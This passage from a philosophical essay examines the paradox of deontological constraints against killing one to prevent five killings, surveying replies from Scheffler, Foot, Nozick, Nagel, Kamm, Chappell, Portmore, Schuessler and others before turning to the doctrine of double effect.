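A deontologist should dispute this last step. She can agree that killings are objectionable and add that the sixth stranger has a claim against the woman, which he would have no matter how many other killings were about to happen. Scheffler said that anyone who believes in constraints has to give some reason for them besides the badness of what they forbid. That is a fair demand, but he didn't show that there could be no such claim. A consequentialist who treated the puzzle as a proof would be assuming that no such reason exists, and so would be begging the question after all.

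### Two ways to defend constraints

Scheffler thought that a deontologist could meet the demand in two ways. The first was to show that constraints fit maximizing rationality, perhaps by finding some important fact about people that a moral theory can give enough weight only by including constraints. In his book he had defended a different departure from consequentialism with a similar argument. He held that people may give their own projects more weight than an impartial observer would, because this permission takes account of how people naturally care about their own lives. But he couldn't see how to do the same for constraints. A musician's attachment to her music may explain why she needn't give every evening to charity, but it doesn't explain why she may not kill one stranger to prevent five killings if she is willing to.

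The deontologist could instead argue that rationality involves more than maximizing, and that constraints belong to another part of it that people also recognise. Scheffler warned that pointing out that constraints seem natural would not be enough to show this. The reasoning against them seems natural too, so human reason might be "at war with itself".

Foot later took a similar approach. She told Voorhoeve that she owed the idea to her friend Warren Quinn, who had asked why practical rationality would matter so much if it could be rational to do despicable things. Philosophers had usually started with a theory of rationality, such as getting as much of what one wants as possible, and then tried to show that moral behaviour was rational by that standard. Foot concluded that they had it backwards and that "rationality must pass the test of morality". She gave the example of a young smoker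 who says he doesn't care whether he gets lung cancer in twenty years. He may be doing what he wants, but most people would still call him silly. Foot asked why, if ignoring his own future is a failure of reason, ignoring justice isn't one too.

That is a strong reply to someone who thinks that only self-interest is rational. It is weaker against Scheffler's puzzle, because a consequentialist who wants as few killings as possible isn't ignoring morality. He can agree that rationality must pass morality's test, and then say that morality requires the woman to kill. Foot would first have to show that justice forbids it. When Voorhoeve asked how she would decide what rights people have, she said she would argue from "the good that hangs on it". Society depends, for instance, on a strict rule against killing someone and taking his tools. A consequentialist would ask why the rule should still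 hold in the rare case where breaking it does more of the same good.

Foot knew her paper on utilitarianism had not settled the matter. Near the end she wrote that "we simply do not have a satisfactory theory of morality". She agreed with T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher developing a rival to utilitarianism, that the real answer would have to come from theories like his. Until then, she wanted people to treat the consequentialist's "best state of affairs" as "simply a blank" and to seriously consider the other theories.

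## Why not kill one person to prevent five killings?

Scheffler's puzzle about the six people remains even if we leave the consequentialist's "best state of affairs" blank, as Foot wanted. He asked deontologists for a reason for constraints other than the badness of the acts those constraints forbid, and several have offered one.

### Limits and goals

Robert Nozick answered his own version of the puzzle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He said a moral theory can include rights in its goal, so that everyone should minimise the total number of violations. He called this a "utilitarianism of rights", and under it the woman should kill. But rights can also limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including fewer violations. A speed limit usually works this way. A driver must keep below thirty, not minimise speeding in the town, so she breaks the limit if she races after five other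 drivers to make them slow down.

The comparison shows that a constraint is a consistent rule. But we exempt police cars from the speed limit so that they can stop other people from speeding, and a consequentialist will ask why we shouldn't exempt the woman for the same reason.

Nozick replied that people lead separate lives. A patient may sensibly let a dentist hurt him now to spare himself worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. Society is not a person who can give up one part of itself to save the rest. If the woman kills the sixth stranger, he loses the only life he has and gets nothing in return. This is true, but the other five also have only one life each, and their murderers won't compensate them either. The separateness of people explains why nobody can make up the sixth man's loss to him, but not why the woman should let five people suffer the same loss.

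McNaughton and Rawling (1998), in *On Defending Deontology*, explain why a deontologist can't defeat consequentialism by saying that it overlooks some value, such as respect for persons. However bad disrespect is, the consequentialist can recommend treating one person disrespectfully to prevent two others from being treated that way. McNaughton and Rawling call this the "consequentialist vacuum cleaner", because it sucks up any value that a deontologist puts forward.

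### Nagel and the person who acts

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel looked for the answer in the position of the person acting. He treated constraints as agent-relative reasons, which limit what a person may do both for goals that everyone shares, such as reducing the number of killings, and for her own goals, such as saving her children.

In Nagel's best-known example, a driver crashes on a lonely road and his passengers are badly hurt. The only working car nearby belongs to an old woman, who panics and locks herself in her bathroom, leaving her small grandchild outside. The driver could probably get the keys by twisting the child's arm. From an outside point of view, the child's sore arm is a much smaller evil than what may happen to the passengers. But the driver would have to make the child's pain his aim, and twist harder if it didn't hurt enough.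 Nagel thought this counts heavily against the act from the driver's own point of view, and that is where the driver has to decide from.

Critics find this self-absorbed. The five people about to die could ask the woman why her own innocence matters more than their lives. Nagel's defenders can reply that her reason not to kill concerns the sixth stranger, even though it applies specially to her. A father's duty to feed his child is likewise his own, but he would normally feed the child for the child's sake, not to avoid doing wrong himself.

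McNaughton and Rawling draw on Ross to develop this answer. Ross complained that consequentialists treat our neighbours only as people we might benefit, and forget that we may also have made them promises. A person may have to keep her promise even if breaking it would lead other people to keep more of theirs. If that is right, duties that don't aim at the most good are not in general paradoxical. McNaughton and Rawling admit that constraints differ from these duties, because constraints protect complete strangers. They suggest that someone who tortures a man stands in a terrible relationship to him, unlike someone who fails to prevent the torture.

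They don't offer this as a proof. Like Bentham, they think that "justification has to stop somewhere", and for them it stops at the ban on treating people in certain ways. They therefore give no further reason to a reader who doubts that the ban holds when breaking it would save five lives.

### Inviolability

The American philosopher Frances Kamm argues that a constraint expresses a status that every person has, which she calls inviolability. This status depends on what others are permitted to do to a person, not on what actually happens to him. If morality allowed the woman to kill the sixth stranger, all six would lack a protection, since any of them might one day be the person whose death would prevent more deaths. If morality forbids the killing, all six have that protection. Even the five who are murdered have it, because their murderers wrong them without changing what anyone was entitled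 to do to them.

The appeal to inviolability is a clever answer to consequentialists who treat inviolability as one more good to promote. Killing one person to save five cannot increase people's inviolability, because if the killing were permitted, nobody would have been inviolable in the first place.

But a morality that permitted the killing would also give people a status, that of someone whom others must save even by killing an innocent person. The five might well think that this status shows them more respect than a morality that forbids others to save them in this way. Kamm needs a reason for ranking inviolability above this status, and a consequentialist won't accept that being killed is worse than being left to a murderer.

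Nagel turned the idea into an argument in a later essay, "Personal Rights and Public Space" (1995). We would all be worse off if we had no rights, he wrote, and therefore we have them. McNaughton and Rawling object that a claim doesn't become true because it would be better if it were true. It would be better if nobody suffered, but people do. Nagel himself had called this a "curious type of argument" and worried that it was circular, since "inviolability" seems to be just another name for having rights. He thought it might still be acceptable in ethics, but McNaughton and Rawling see no reason to make an exception for ethics.

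They also consider whether the value might lie in people's sense of their own worth, which could grow if everyone believed in rights. But that would make it another good outcome to promote, and someone might spread the belief most effectively by violating a few rights himself. And if a deontologist defends constraints by saying that a world with them is better overall, she has to count the harms in that world too. More people may suffer violations in it, because decent people can do less to stop wrongdoers. Her defense would then depend on a calculation that might come out against constraints.

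Given these objections, we can't prove that constraints exist by appealing to the value of having them. People who already believe in a constraint can still accept Kamm's description of what it expresses, but that description won't persuade anyone else.

### The Kantian answer

Followers of Kant reject the puzzle's assumption that the point of acting is to produce something good. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant held that a person is an end in the sense of someone we must never act against, rather than a result to bring about. Christine Korsgaard, an American Kantian, has similarly argued that morality is about how people should relate to one another rather than what they should bring about. If so, the woman's refusal to kill isn't an inefficient way of reducing killings, because she wasn't trying to reduce them by every possible means. Similarly, a man who betrayed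 his friend so that five strangers would stay loyal to theirs would have misunderstood what friendship requires of him.

David Cummiskey, the consequentialist who reviewed Hurley's book, had argued in *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996) that Kant's starting point supports the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that if people matter so much because they can reason and choose, the woman should save as many of them as she can. Kantians will reply that respecting people is different from keeping as many of them alive as possible, but they still have to explain what respect for the five requires.

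Part of the explanation may be that respect extends beyond a single choice. Herman (2024), in *Duty and Deontology*, criticises modern deontologists for asking only which option a person must take or avoid, as if morality required nothing between hard choices. She suspects that duties have a more complex structure. One possible example comes from a Kantian commenter on a philosophy blog, who said that people who may not kill an innocent person have a duty to build a justice system that severely punishes anyone who puts others in such a position. That answers the complaint that Kantians are indifferent to the five, although it won't save them in the case at hand.

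The Kantian answer is enough to meet the charge of paradox. A consequentialist who insists that acting must aim at the best result assumes what Kantians deny, though their denial gives him no reason to change his mind.

### What a bystander should hope

On Nagel's account, the reason against killing is the woman's alone, which awkwardly seems to leave bystanders free to hope that she kills. Setiya argued in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018) that everyone should hope she doesn't.

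The consequentialist Richard Yetter Chappell thinks deontologists ought to agree with Setiya. In *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), he imagines a man on a footbridge who could stop a runaway trolley from killing five people by pushing a stranger in front of it. A bystander who takes Nagel's side shouts at the man to push. The man tells the bystander to do it himself, but the bystander refuses because it would be wrong. When the man points out that it would be just as wrong for him, the bystander agrees but says this is no concern of his. Another bystander, who thinks like Setiya, shouts at the man to stop and perhaps tackles him. Chappell thinks both bystanders are mistaken but finds the second more principled.

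Setiya's view has the surprising consequence that he must prefer *two* ordinary murders to one killing that prevents five. He explains this by following events as they unfold. If murderers will kill five people unless somebody wrongly kills a sixth, things are already as bad as if the five were certain to die. In Setiya's words, "the damage has been done", and killing the sixth only makes matters worse.

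*Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology*, another of Chappell's posts, argues that the badness also seems to compound. Suppose that five utilitarians are each about to kill one person to prevent five murders, and that a sixth person can stop all of them by killing someone. Setiya should want her not to kill. Her killing must then be worse than five killings that are each worse than five murders. One commenter replied that this sounds absurd only because we assume that the badness of an outcome is built from the badness of its parts. If we instead ask what people should want her to do, the commenter argued, the answer is as plausible as the constraint itself. That seems right about how to rank the outcomes. But it is harder to avoid amounts of badness when the question is how *strongly* to prefer one outcome to another, and Chappell's main argument is about strength of preference.

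### Chappell's new paradox

Chappell first sketched the argument in *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020) and set it out premise by premise in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021). Five murderers are each about to kill a different innocent person, and someone, who might as well be the woman, can stop them only by killing a sixth. Chappell compares four outcomes:

- Five Killings: she does nothing, and the five die.
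- One Killing to Prevent Five: she kills the sixth stranger, and the five survive.
- Failed Prevention: she kills the sixth stranger to save the five, but they die anyway.
- Six Killings: she kills the sixth stranger for fun, and the five die too.

Chappell begins by assuming that if one act is wrong and another is permissible, the person choosing should prefer the outcome in which she does the permissible one, and that bystanders should share this preference. Since deontologists think it wrong to kill the sixth stranger, they must all prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.

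Consequentialists often end the argument here by saying that nobody could sensibly prefer five killings to one. Chappell concedes that this would beg the question, because the preference follows directly from what deontologists believe. He accepts the preference for the sake of argument and turns to the cases with six deaths.

He says One Killing to Prevent Five is *vastly* preferable to Failed Prevention, meaning preferable by more than the difference that one ordinary murder makes. The woman does the same thing in both, but in Failed Prevention five more people die and nobody gains. Next, Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings, because the same people die in both and, if motives matter at all, trying to save lives is a better motive than killing for fun. Finally, Five Killings is not vastly preferable to Six Killings, because they differ by exactly one ordinary murder.

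These claims can't all be true together. Suppose each ordinary murder makes the world worse by 10 points, so that Five Killings scores 50 and Six Killings 60. Failed Prevention can't be worse than 60. One Killing to Prevent Five must be worse than Five Killings, so it scores more than 50. The successful attempt and the failed one therefore differ by less than 10 points. But five lives depend on whether the attempt succeeds, so the gap should be far more than 10.

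Chappell concludes that constraints undermine themselves. People believe in them because they take killing very seriously, yet once the woman has killed the sixth stranger, they can't care enough about whether the other five live. Setiya remarks that the damage was done when the murderers threatened the five, which illustrates the difficulty, because it would mean that saving them achieves very little.

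### Success, failure and the size of a preference

The claim about success and failure is the most secure part of the argument. One reader objected that the woman acts equally wrongly whether or not her plan works. Chappell could agree, because he was comparing whole outcomes, not judging her conduct. Once the sixth person is dead, a deontologist has good reason to hope that the five survive, so the premise doesn't beg the question against deontologists.

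She might accept all of Chappell's comparisons and still dispute his claim that, by transitivity, no step in the chain can be larger than the whole distance from Five Killings to Six Killings. Transitivity means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. It doesn't determine how strong those preferences must be. To limit the size of each step, Chappell also needs a single scale on which every outcome has a fixed place.

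A believer in constraints has some reason to doubt that the strengths of her preferences must add up, because different reasons apply in the two comparisons. When she compares success with failure, the sixth stranger dies in both, so the five lives count in full. When she compares success with Five Killings, his claim not to be killed is at stake, and she thinks this claim stops the five lives from counting in favour of killing him.

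The drawback of this reply is that she would give up a great deal to turn Failed Prevention into One Killing to Prevent Five, and a little more to turn that into Five Killings, but much less to turn Failed Prevention directly into Five Killings. Most people would want an explanation of why the intermediate step matters. Even so, Chappell would have to defend a theory about how preferences fit together, because his premises about murder don't include one.

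### Is "preferable" a neutral word?

The assumption that people should prefer permissible acts to wrong ones sounds harmless partly because "prefer" can mean "choose". In that sense it is nearly trivial, since nobody should choose to act wrongly. But Chappell is asking which world people should want, all things considered, and his question also applies to bystanders, who have no choice to make. Some deontologists deny that the answer follows from which act is right. One of his commenters distinguished preferring *to do* something from preferring *that* something happen. On that distinction, the woman can prefer that there be fewer killings even though she should never prefer to kill an innocent person.

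In reply, Chappell grants in *Preferring to Act Wrongly* (2021) that the woman may feel a wistful pull towards saving the five, as a dieter may towards chocolate cake. But a dieter who really thinks eating the cake is preferable must think her diet matters less. Similarly, he thinks that if everyone ought to hope the woman breaks the constraint, the constraint can't matter very much. Deontologists who share the utilitarian's hopes but still call the killing "wrong" have won only a verbal victory.

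Other philosophers accept the split that he finds strange. The post discusses Chris Howard, who argues that the reasons against killing come from the value of particular people and needn't match any reasons for preferring one outcome to another, and Howard Nye, David Plunkett and John Ku, who think that killing one to save five may be wrong even though we should hope it happens. Nye, Plunkett and Ku say it would be "monstrously narcissistic" to care more about following reason than about saving lives.

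Chappell measures how much a duty matters by what people should hope for. He comes close to assuming his conclusion when he argues against people who reject that measure. A reader offered him the case of a bodyguard who must protect his client from a small harm when he could instead spare a bystander a much larger one. The bodyguard may reasonably regret that he isn't free to help the bystander, but his duty still matters. Chappell replied, correctly, that this is a special obligation and not a constraint. The case still casts doubt on his general principle, and he needs to say why constraints should be different.

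Chappell's assumptions also resemble Setiya's definition of consequentialism in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017). On that definition, people should do whatever has the consequences they should prefer, and everyone should prefer the same consequences. Chappell rejects the definition. Still, a deontologist who lets him link right action to preference, and then make the preference the same for everyone, has accepted much of the structure she meant to oppose. The argument is fair against Setiya, who accepts that structure willingly, but Nagel would not accept it.

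### Constraints for oneself only

Nagel's kind of deontologist can avoid the paradox by giving special weight to her own acts. Suppose that, from her point of view, a killing by her counts as 60 points of badness and a killing by anyone else counts as 10. Five Killings then scores 50, One Killing to Prevent Five scores 60, and Failed Prevention and Six Killings each score 110. She prefers not to kill, and also cares a great deal about whether an attempt to prevent the five killings succeeds. The paradox returns only when she considers someone else's choice, and she can then deny that she should want that person to obey the constraint.

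A lot therefore depends on what bystanders should prefer. Chappell's footbridge story makes Nagel's bystander look ridiculous, and even Cox and Hammerton, who criticise Setiya's theory, find it highly plausible in the cases they discuss that others should prefer a person to do what morality requires of her. But the bystander needn't cheer, since he can be appalled by the five murderers, and not by the woman who rightly refuses to kill, while still wishing that fewer people would die. When a reader suggested this, Chappell agreed that one could respond this way.

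The same reader described six people who each want to kill someone for fun, where the sixth, by succeeding, would happen to make the other five fail. Chappell admitted that an impartial bystander should, intuitively, prefer that only the sixth succeed, and that he wasn't sure how to reconcile this with the rest of what deontologists should say. Deontologists might answer that bystanders should oppose only killing someone *as a means*. But then they would have to prefer a killing for fun that accidentally saves five people to one that saves them on purpose.

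Chappell's conclusion has narrowed over time. The abstract of his Singapore talk, *Preference and Prevention* (2022), concludes that we must reject constraints. The summary of the paper published in the journal *Free & Equal* (2025) concludes only that people who accept constraints for themselves cannot, if they care enough about others, always want others to obey them too. On that reading, the argument counts against Setiya's bystander but still allows the woman to refuse.

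In *Replacing Unfortunate Norms* (2026), Chappell challenges deontologists who settle for this. He argues that either consequentialism is correct, or morality is lamentable and benevolent people should work together against it. He complains that some readers took an earlier version of the argument for mere insistence. Foot would have disputed his claim about benevolence, since she thought that a benevolent person does not wish for unjust killings, even useful ones. The challenge is harder for deontologists who agree that we should hope the woman kills, because they must explain why she should obey a rule that everyone, including the woman herself, has good reason to hope she breaks.

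## Counting the wrong act as part of the outcome

Chappell's challenge assumes that the woman has good reason to hope she breaks the constraint. Some consequentialists deny this and agree with deontologists that she must not kill. They think the killing is itself part of the outcome, and bad enough to outweigh the lives it would save, so the end isn't good enough to justify the means.

Philosophers call this move consequentializing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that people who make it keep the principle that an act is right if no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome, but change the ranking until the verdicts match those of another theory. For example, some people hold that lying and murder are wrong because God forbids them in the Ten Commandments. A consequentialist can reach the same verdicts by ranking every outcome in which a person keeps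 the commandments above every outcome in which he breaks one. He would then condemn lying and murder because of how their outcomes rank, rather than because God forbids them.

Muñoz distinguishes an act's narrow outcome, which is its effects, from its broad outcome, which also includes the act. Counting a wrong act as part of the outcome requires the broad notion. If a police chief frames an innocent man to stop a riot, the narrow outcome includes the end of the riot and the man's imprisonment, while the broad outcome also includes the framing.

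### A penalty for every killing

Suppose each death makes the world worse by 10 points, and a killing adds 50 more for the act itself. In Transplant, the surgeon who cuts up his healthy patient makes the world worse by 60 points. If he lets the five die of their diseases, the loss is only 50. A consequentialist can therefore forbid the operation. It may be hard to believe that a killing is so much worse than a death, but Mark Schroeder (2007) points out in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'* that such cases don't threaten consequentialism as such.

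The penalty doesn't rule out killing for the woman who faces five murderers. Her killing counts as 60 points of harm and the five murders count as 300, so by this scoring she should kill. Raising the penalty to 1,000 changes the totals to 1,010 and 5,050. Five killings are still five times as bad as one, however large the penalty is.

The consequentialist also can't say that her own killings are worse than other people's. Schroeder imagines three men, Franz, Hans and Jens, and supposes that Franz may not murder even to prevent the other two from murdering. If a murder by Franz is 130 points bad and one by Hans or Jens is 60, Franz must not murder, since 130 is more than 120. But then Hans and Jens ought *both* to murder if that would stop Franz. The constraint is supposed to bind all three, and no single set of numbers can make each man's murder worse than the other two put together.

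Setiya's agent-neutral ranking escapes this by penalising only killings that prevent other killings, but it has the odd results that Chappell drew out.

### A ranking for each person

The more common solution is to give up the single ranking and have each person rank outcomes for himself, with a special penalty on his own killings. Nagel's kind of deontologist could do this to avoid Chappell's paradox. Value is then agent-relative, which means that one outcome can be better relative to Franz and worse relative to Hans.

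Suppose the woman counts a killing by anyone else as 60 points of badness and a killing by herself as 600. Refusing then totals 300 points and killing totals 600, so she should refuse. Anyone else in her place would count his own killing as 600 and also refuse. This restores the constraint against killing, even though everyone still does what ranks highest.

These weights also limit the ban on killing. If her killing would prevent eleven murders, refusing has a badness of 660, and she should kill. An absolute ban would need an infinite penalty. Andrew Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, notes that a deontologist might reasonably find such values unbelievable. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong would have to rank one lie of her own today as worse than any number of lies told by others, or by herself tomorrow.

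An agent's future acts raise a further difficulty. Frances Kamm described a person who has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless she shoots a bystander and lays his body over it. She would be the killer whichever she chose. If each killing has a badness of 600, shooting adds 600 and refusing adds 3,000, so by this count she should shoot. Kamm found this conclusion unacceptable, and most deontologists would agree.

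One repair is to make the ranking relative to times as well as to people. A killing the woman is committing now might count as 6,000 points, her earlier and later killings as 600 each, and other people's as 60. Shooting is then worse than refusing, by 6,000 points to 3,000, so she must refuse. But she should still kill to prevent eleven deaths from her own bombs, or 101 murders by others.

The repair may be unnecessary if she hasn't yet chosen to commit the later killings. Someone who says she must kill one person today to stop herself from killing five tomorrow can usually just refrain on both days. But the bomb is already ticking, so refraining from further killing won't save its victims.

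### Portmore's Kantian ranking

By this stage the numbers look chosen to fit the verdicts. Douglas Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, tries to give the ranking an independent basis. On his principle, an act is permissible if and only if the person has no alternative whose outcome she ought to prefer. He uses "ought to prefer" instead of "better" because the two can differ. A father ought to prefer that his daughter survive a shipwreck, even if it would be slightly better, from an impartial standpoint, for a stranger to survive instead.

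The change also helps with Mark Schroeder's complaint about the phrase "good relative to Franz". It can't mean "good for Franz", since Franz may lose everything he has by keeping to a constraint. If it is only a label for whatever ranking yields the desired verdicts, Schroeder wrote, we might as well call it "orange relative to Franz", and nobody would find that a compelling basis for morality. Asking what a father should prefer helps because people do have opinions about that.

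Portmore takes his account of value from Kant, who thought that we should respect people and not treat them as results to bring about. He derives from this duty of respect a duty to aim never to treat anyone as a mere means. This aim generally takes priority over reducing the number of murders, so the woman ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't kill.

By his definition, you treat someone as a mere means if you use them for a purpose without their free and informed consent, when they could reasonably refuse to give it. They can reasonably refuse if they have at least as much to lose as any other single person. Giving Juan a severe headache to spare several people mild ones treats him as a mere means, but giving him the same headache to save several lives does not. The sixth stranger could lose his life, which is as much as any of the five could lose, so he can reasonably refuse.

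This definition deals with the bomb case without giving special weight to the present. The woman already treated five people as mere means when she planted the bomb, and she can't change that now. She can only decide whether to treat a sixth person the same way.

It also answers the charge that she only wants to keep her hands clean. Portmore imagines that you have given Valentino a double dose of poison, while Yasmin has given single doses to two other people. You have enough antidote for Valentino or for both of Yasmin's victims. Someone worried about her own record would save Valentino, to avoid becoming a murderer. Portmore says you may save the two, because you have already wronged Valentino and are now only choosing how many people die.

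The priority has limits. Portmore would let someone commit one murder to prevent more than a certain number of others, and he sets that number higher for murders by other people than for murders she would commit herself. He suggests hundreds for other people's and dozens for her own. He therefore has to drop Kant's claim that a person's worth is beyond comparison with anything else. He thinks that claim would in any case forbid killing in self-defence.

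Portmore gives two reasons for relying on aims rather than a constraint. First, deontologists already believe in the aims he uses. Someone who breaks a small promise to save a life should still regret breaking it, so keeping it must have been one of her aims. If aims and their weights can explain every verdict, a separate ban is unnecessary. Second, weights can handle unclear cases. Suppose Lupe was so drunk when she promised her vote to a candidate that there is no fact about whether she really promised. A flat ban on promise-breaking does not settle whether she may vote for someone else, but Portmore can weigh her aim of not breaking her word against the good of electing a better candidate.

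Portmore's evidence that people care specially about their *own* wrongs is weaker. Joe has promised to help three friends move house, but he can help only Mark or both Bill and Frank. Portmore thinks Joe should let Mark down in this case, but should not do so merely so that another man, David, can keep promises to Bill and Frank. He concludes that people have a special responsibility for their own promises. But in the first case Joe will break a promise whatever he does, while in the second he could keep his word completely. A deontologist can explain the different verdicts by that alone.

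### Which comes first, the ranking or the verdict?

W. D. Ross thought that theories of this kind get the explanation backwards. If promise-breaking is bad, he argued, it is bad because it is wrong. The objection defeats the crudest way of consequentializing, which ranks every outcome of a permitted act above every outcome of a forbidden one. Someone who builds the ranking that way can't then say that the woman's killing is wrong *because* it ranks lower, since he ranked it lower only because he had already decided it was wrong.

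Portmore instead starts with separate judgments about what people should prefer and what they should do, and revises each in light of the other until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how the two can differ. Sergio can save only one of two groups of drowning people, and a mother's child is in the smaller group. She ought to prefer that he save her child's group even if he ought to save the larger one, so a judgment about what she should prefer is not just a judgment about what he should do.

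Muñoz makes the circularity objection only in passing, saying that calling the killing worse because it is wrong "gets the explanation backwards". He adds that a consequentialist who denies that rights exist apart from outcomes can't call the killing worse because it violates a right, either. Such a consequentialist has to say that killing is just bad, with no further explanation. Muñoz's main argument is that anyone who says this has given up their reason for being a consequentialist.

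Muñoz concludes that consequentialism is most compelling "when it lets us get away with murder". He thinks it appeals to us because we picture acting as producing results. If that is all acting is, only a bad result could make an act wrong. But suppose a villain can make people vanish by willing it. In one case, five people will vanish unless he makes a sixth vanish, and he does. In another, all six are about to vanish, and he can save either the five or the one. He saves the five. In both cases one person is gone and five are alive, so the effects are the same. Anyone who thinks the villain acts worse in the first case must appeal to something other than effects, such as the fact that the sixth person was in no danger until the villain chose him. Once facts like that count, a promise or a right may count too, and they can count against the act directly.

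The argument works well against a bare penalty of 50 points, but Portmore explains the penalty by disrespect for the victim. Muñoz answers that the killing is disrespectful only because it is a killing without consent, so the badness remains unexplained. That seems too quick, because a Kantian would say that respect is the explanation. But if respect for the sixth person explains why the woman should prefer not to kill him, it could equally explain why she shouldn't kill him, without any appeal to her preferences. Portmore appeals to her preferences because he believes that every intentional act aims at some end, and that reasons for acting come from reasons for wanting the end. He gives a deontologist who doubts the second claim little reason to accept it.

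### Separate accounts

In *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, Rudolf Schuessler (2020) argues that deontologists should avoid special rankings altogether. In his view, a lie is equally bad whoever tells it, but under his principle of Separate Accountability, mature people answer for their own actions and not for those of other mature people.

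He compares moral agents to managers in a firm who each look after one client's account. The money belongs to the firm and is worth the same in every account, but a manager may not run up losses in her own account to prevent larger losses in a colleague's. Using the earlier figures, the woman can agree that five murders subtract 300 points and one subtracts 60, whoever commits them. The 60 goes on her account if she kills, and the 300 goes on the murderers' accounts if she refuses. She is also responsible for failing to use permissible means, so neglecting to call the police might put 5 points on her account, and her best course is to call them and not to kill.

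This fits ordinary thinking better than the claim that her own killing is ten times worse. It also lets her admit that the murders are the greater evil, which agent-relative value obscures. Schuessler treats her future acts in the same way. A responsible person can always decline to torture tomorrow, and if she has gone mad by then, she won't be accountable for what she does. The planted bomb is a harder case for this view. He would presumably have to say that the wrong counted against her when she planted it, not when the victims die.

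A consequentialist will ask why the woman should mind her own account when the firm is losing 300. Schuessler answers that separate accounts best express human freedom and dignity, and that deontologists should hold that this matters more than any loss the system allows. He denies that the reason is her moral purity. He imagines an evil emperor who will torture everybody unless they all adopt consequentialist accounting, and says that a hard-nosed deontologist would still refuse. Schuessler is reconstructing how such a person thinks, and he doesn't defend the view as reasonable. As an argument it would beg the question, because anyone who doubts that the woman should let five people die will also doubt that a system requiring it has supreme value.

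### Whether the saying becomes empty

If consequentializing works, the woman can agree that only results justify an act and still refuse to kill, because her killing is one of the results. Someone who thinks she should kill can accept the same principle, so the two no longer disagree about whether the end justifies the means.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, warns that if every moral theory can take this form, "an act is right if and only if it maximises the good" means only that right acts are right. He argues that some theories can't take it. Suppose an act is permissible if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being that the best alternative would. Given options worth 80, 100 and 120, the 80 is wrong and the 100 is permissible. Replace the 120 with an option worth 60, and both the 80 and the 100 are permissible. No fixed ranking of outcomes can yield both verdicts if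 the right options are the top-ranked ones. Theories on which a person may face only wrong options can't take this form either, because a complete ranking of a finite number of options always has at least one option at the top. Brown also excludes agent-relative theories, arguing that they give people many goods to maximise rather than one.

His exceptions keep the principle from being a tautology, but they don't help with the woman's choice. If a single ranking adds up killings, the saying has content and implies that she must kill. It is compatible with either choice if each person has a separate ranking.

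Some consequentializers welcome this. James Dreier compares the two theories to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which are different ways of stating the same temperature. But Andrew Schroeder points out that nobody can combine this view with the claim that consequentialism is especially attractive. If "best" only means "most worthy of choice", it is true by definition that we may always do what is best, and deontologists can accept that. Moore tried to win the argument by defining "right" in terms of "good". This definition explains "good" in terms of "right", and it is no more successful. Other theories could use the same method. A Kantian could declare that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises happiness, and then count Bentham as a Kantian.

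Consequentializing does show that a deontologist can't refute consequentialism just by describing a wrong act with the best results, because her opponent may not accept her ranking of the results. But a consequentialist who adds up the deaths and ignores who does the killing must defend his ranking too, and so must anyone who gives her own killings ten times the weight. Portmore defends his ranking by appealing to the respect that the woman owes the sixth stranger, which a deontologist can accept without ranking anything. He admits that he can't see a real difference between weighing aims, as he does, and weighing moral reasons for and against an act. Ross weighed reasons this way and thought he was arguing against consequentialism.

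## Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Portmore took his idea of respect from Kant, whose account of what is wrong with a bad means is still the best known. In the *Groundwork*, Kant told people never to treat humanity, in themselves or others, merely as a means, but always also as an end, a principle philosophers call the formula of humanity. By "humanity" Kant meant roughly the capacity to reason and to choose one's own ends.

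The formula allows using people as a means. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, and the driver uses the passenger to earn a living, but each has agreed to the exchange and could have refused it. The word "merely" limits the ban to cases where such agreement is missing. Kant's example is a man who borrows money with a promise to repay it that he knows he won't keep. The lender can't agree to what the borrower is really doing, because the plan works only if the lender doesn't know about it.

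Some deontologists base their theory on a right not to be used for others' benefit without consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can test for such use by imagining that the victim isn't there. In Transplant, the surgeon could save nobody if the healthy patient had stayed at home. In Foot's trolley problem, the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty, so a bystander who diverts the trolley harms the one person there without using him. If she pushes a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley, she uses him. Many people think that she may divert the trolley but not push the man, though each act kills one person and saves five.

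A ban on using people can't be the whole of morality. If a driver runs over a man lying in the road because she is rushing five patients to hospital, she isn't using him. Deontologists who rely only on the ban therefore have to judge her by results, and driving on has better results than stopping.

The formula also leaves open what people may refuse. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains that T. M. Scanlon, much like Portmore, reads it as ruling out treatment that people could reasonably refuse. A consequentialist can accept this reading and say that the healthy patient's refusal is unreasonable because five people will die as a result. The formula therefore makes the deontologist's complaint more exact than "the means are bad", but it gives someone who doubts that one person may refuse to die for five no reason to accept that complaint.

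### The conditions of double effect

An older tradition looks at what the person acting intends. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Catholic writers developed this into the principle of double effect, which holds that harm foreseen as a side effect may be permissible where the same harm intended as a means would not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version by Joseph Mangan from 1949, with four conditions that an act must meet:

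- The act must be good in itself, or at least neutral.
- The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect must not be the means of producing the good one.
- The reason for permitting the bad effect must be serious enough.

Philosophers usually illustrate the conditions with two pilots. Suppose both are fighting a just war, and each raid will kill a hundred civilians and hasten victory by the same amount. The tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill people who live nearby. The terror bomber kills civilians so that their government will surrender for fear of more deaths.

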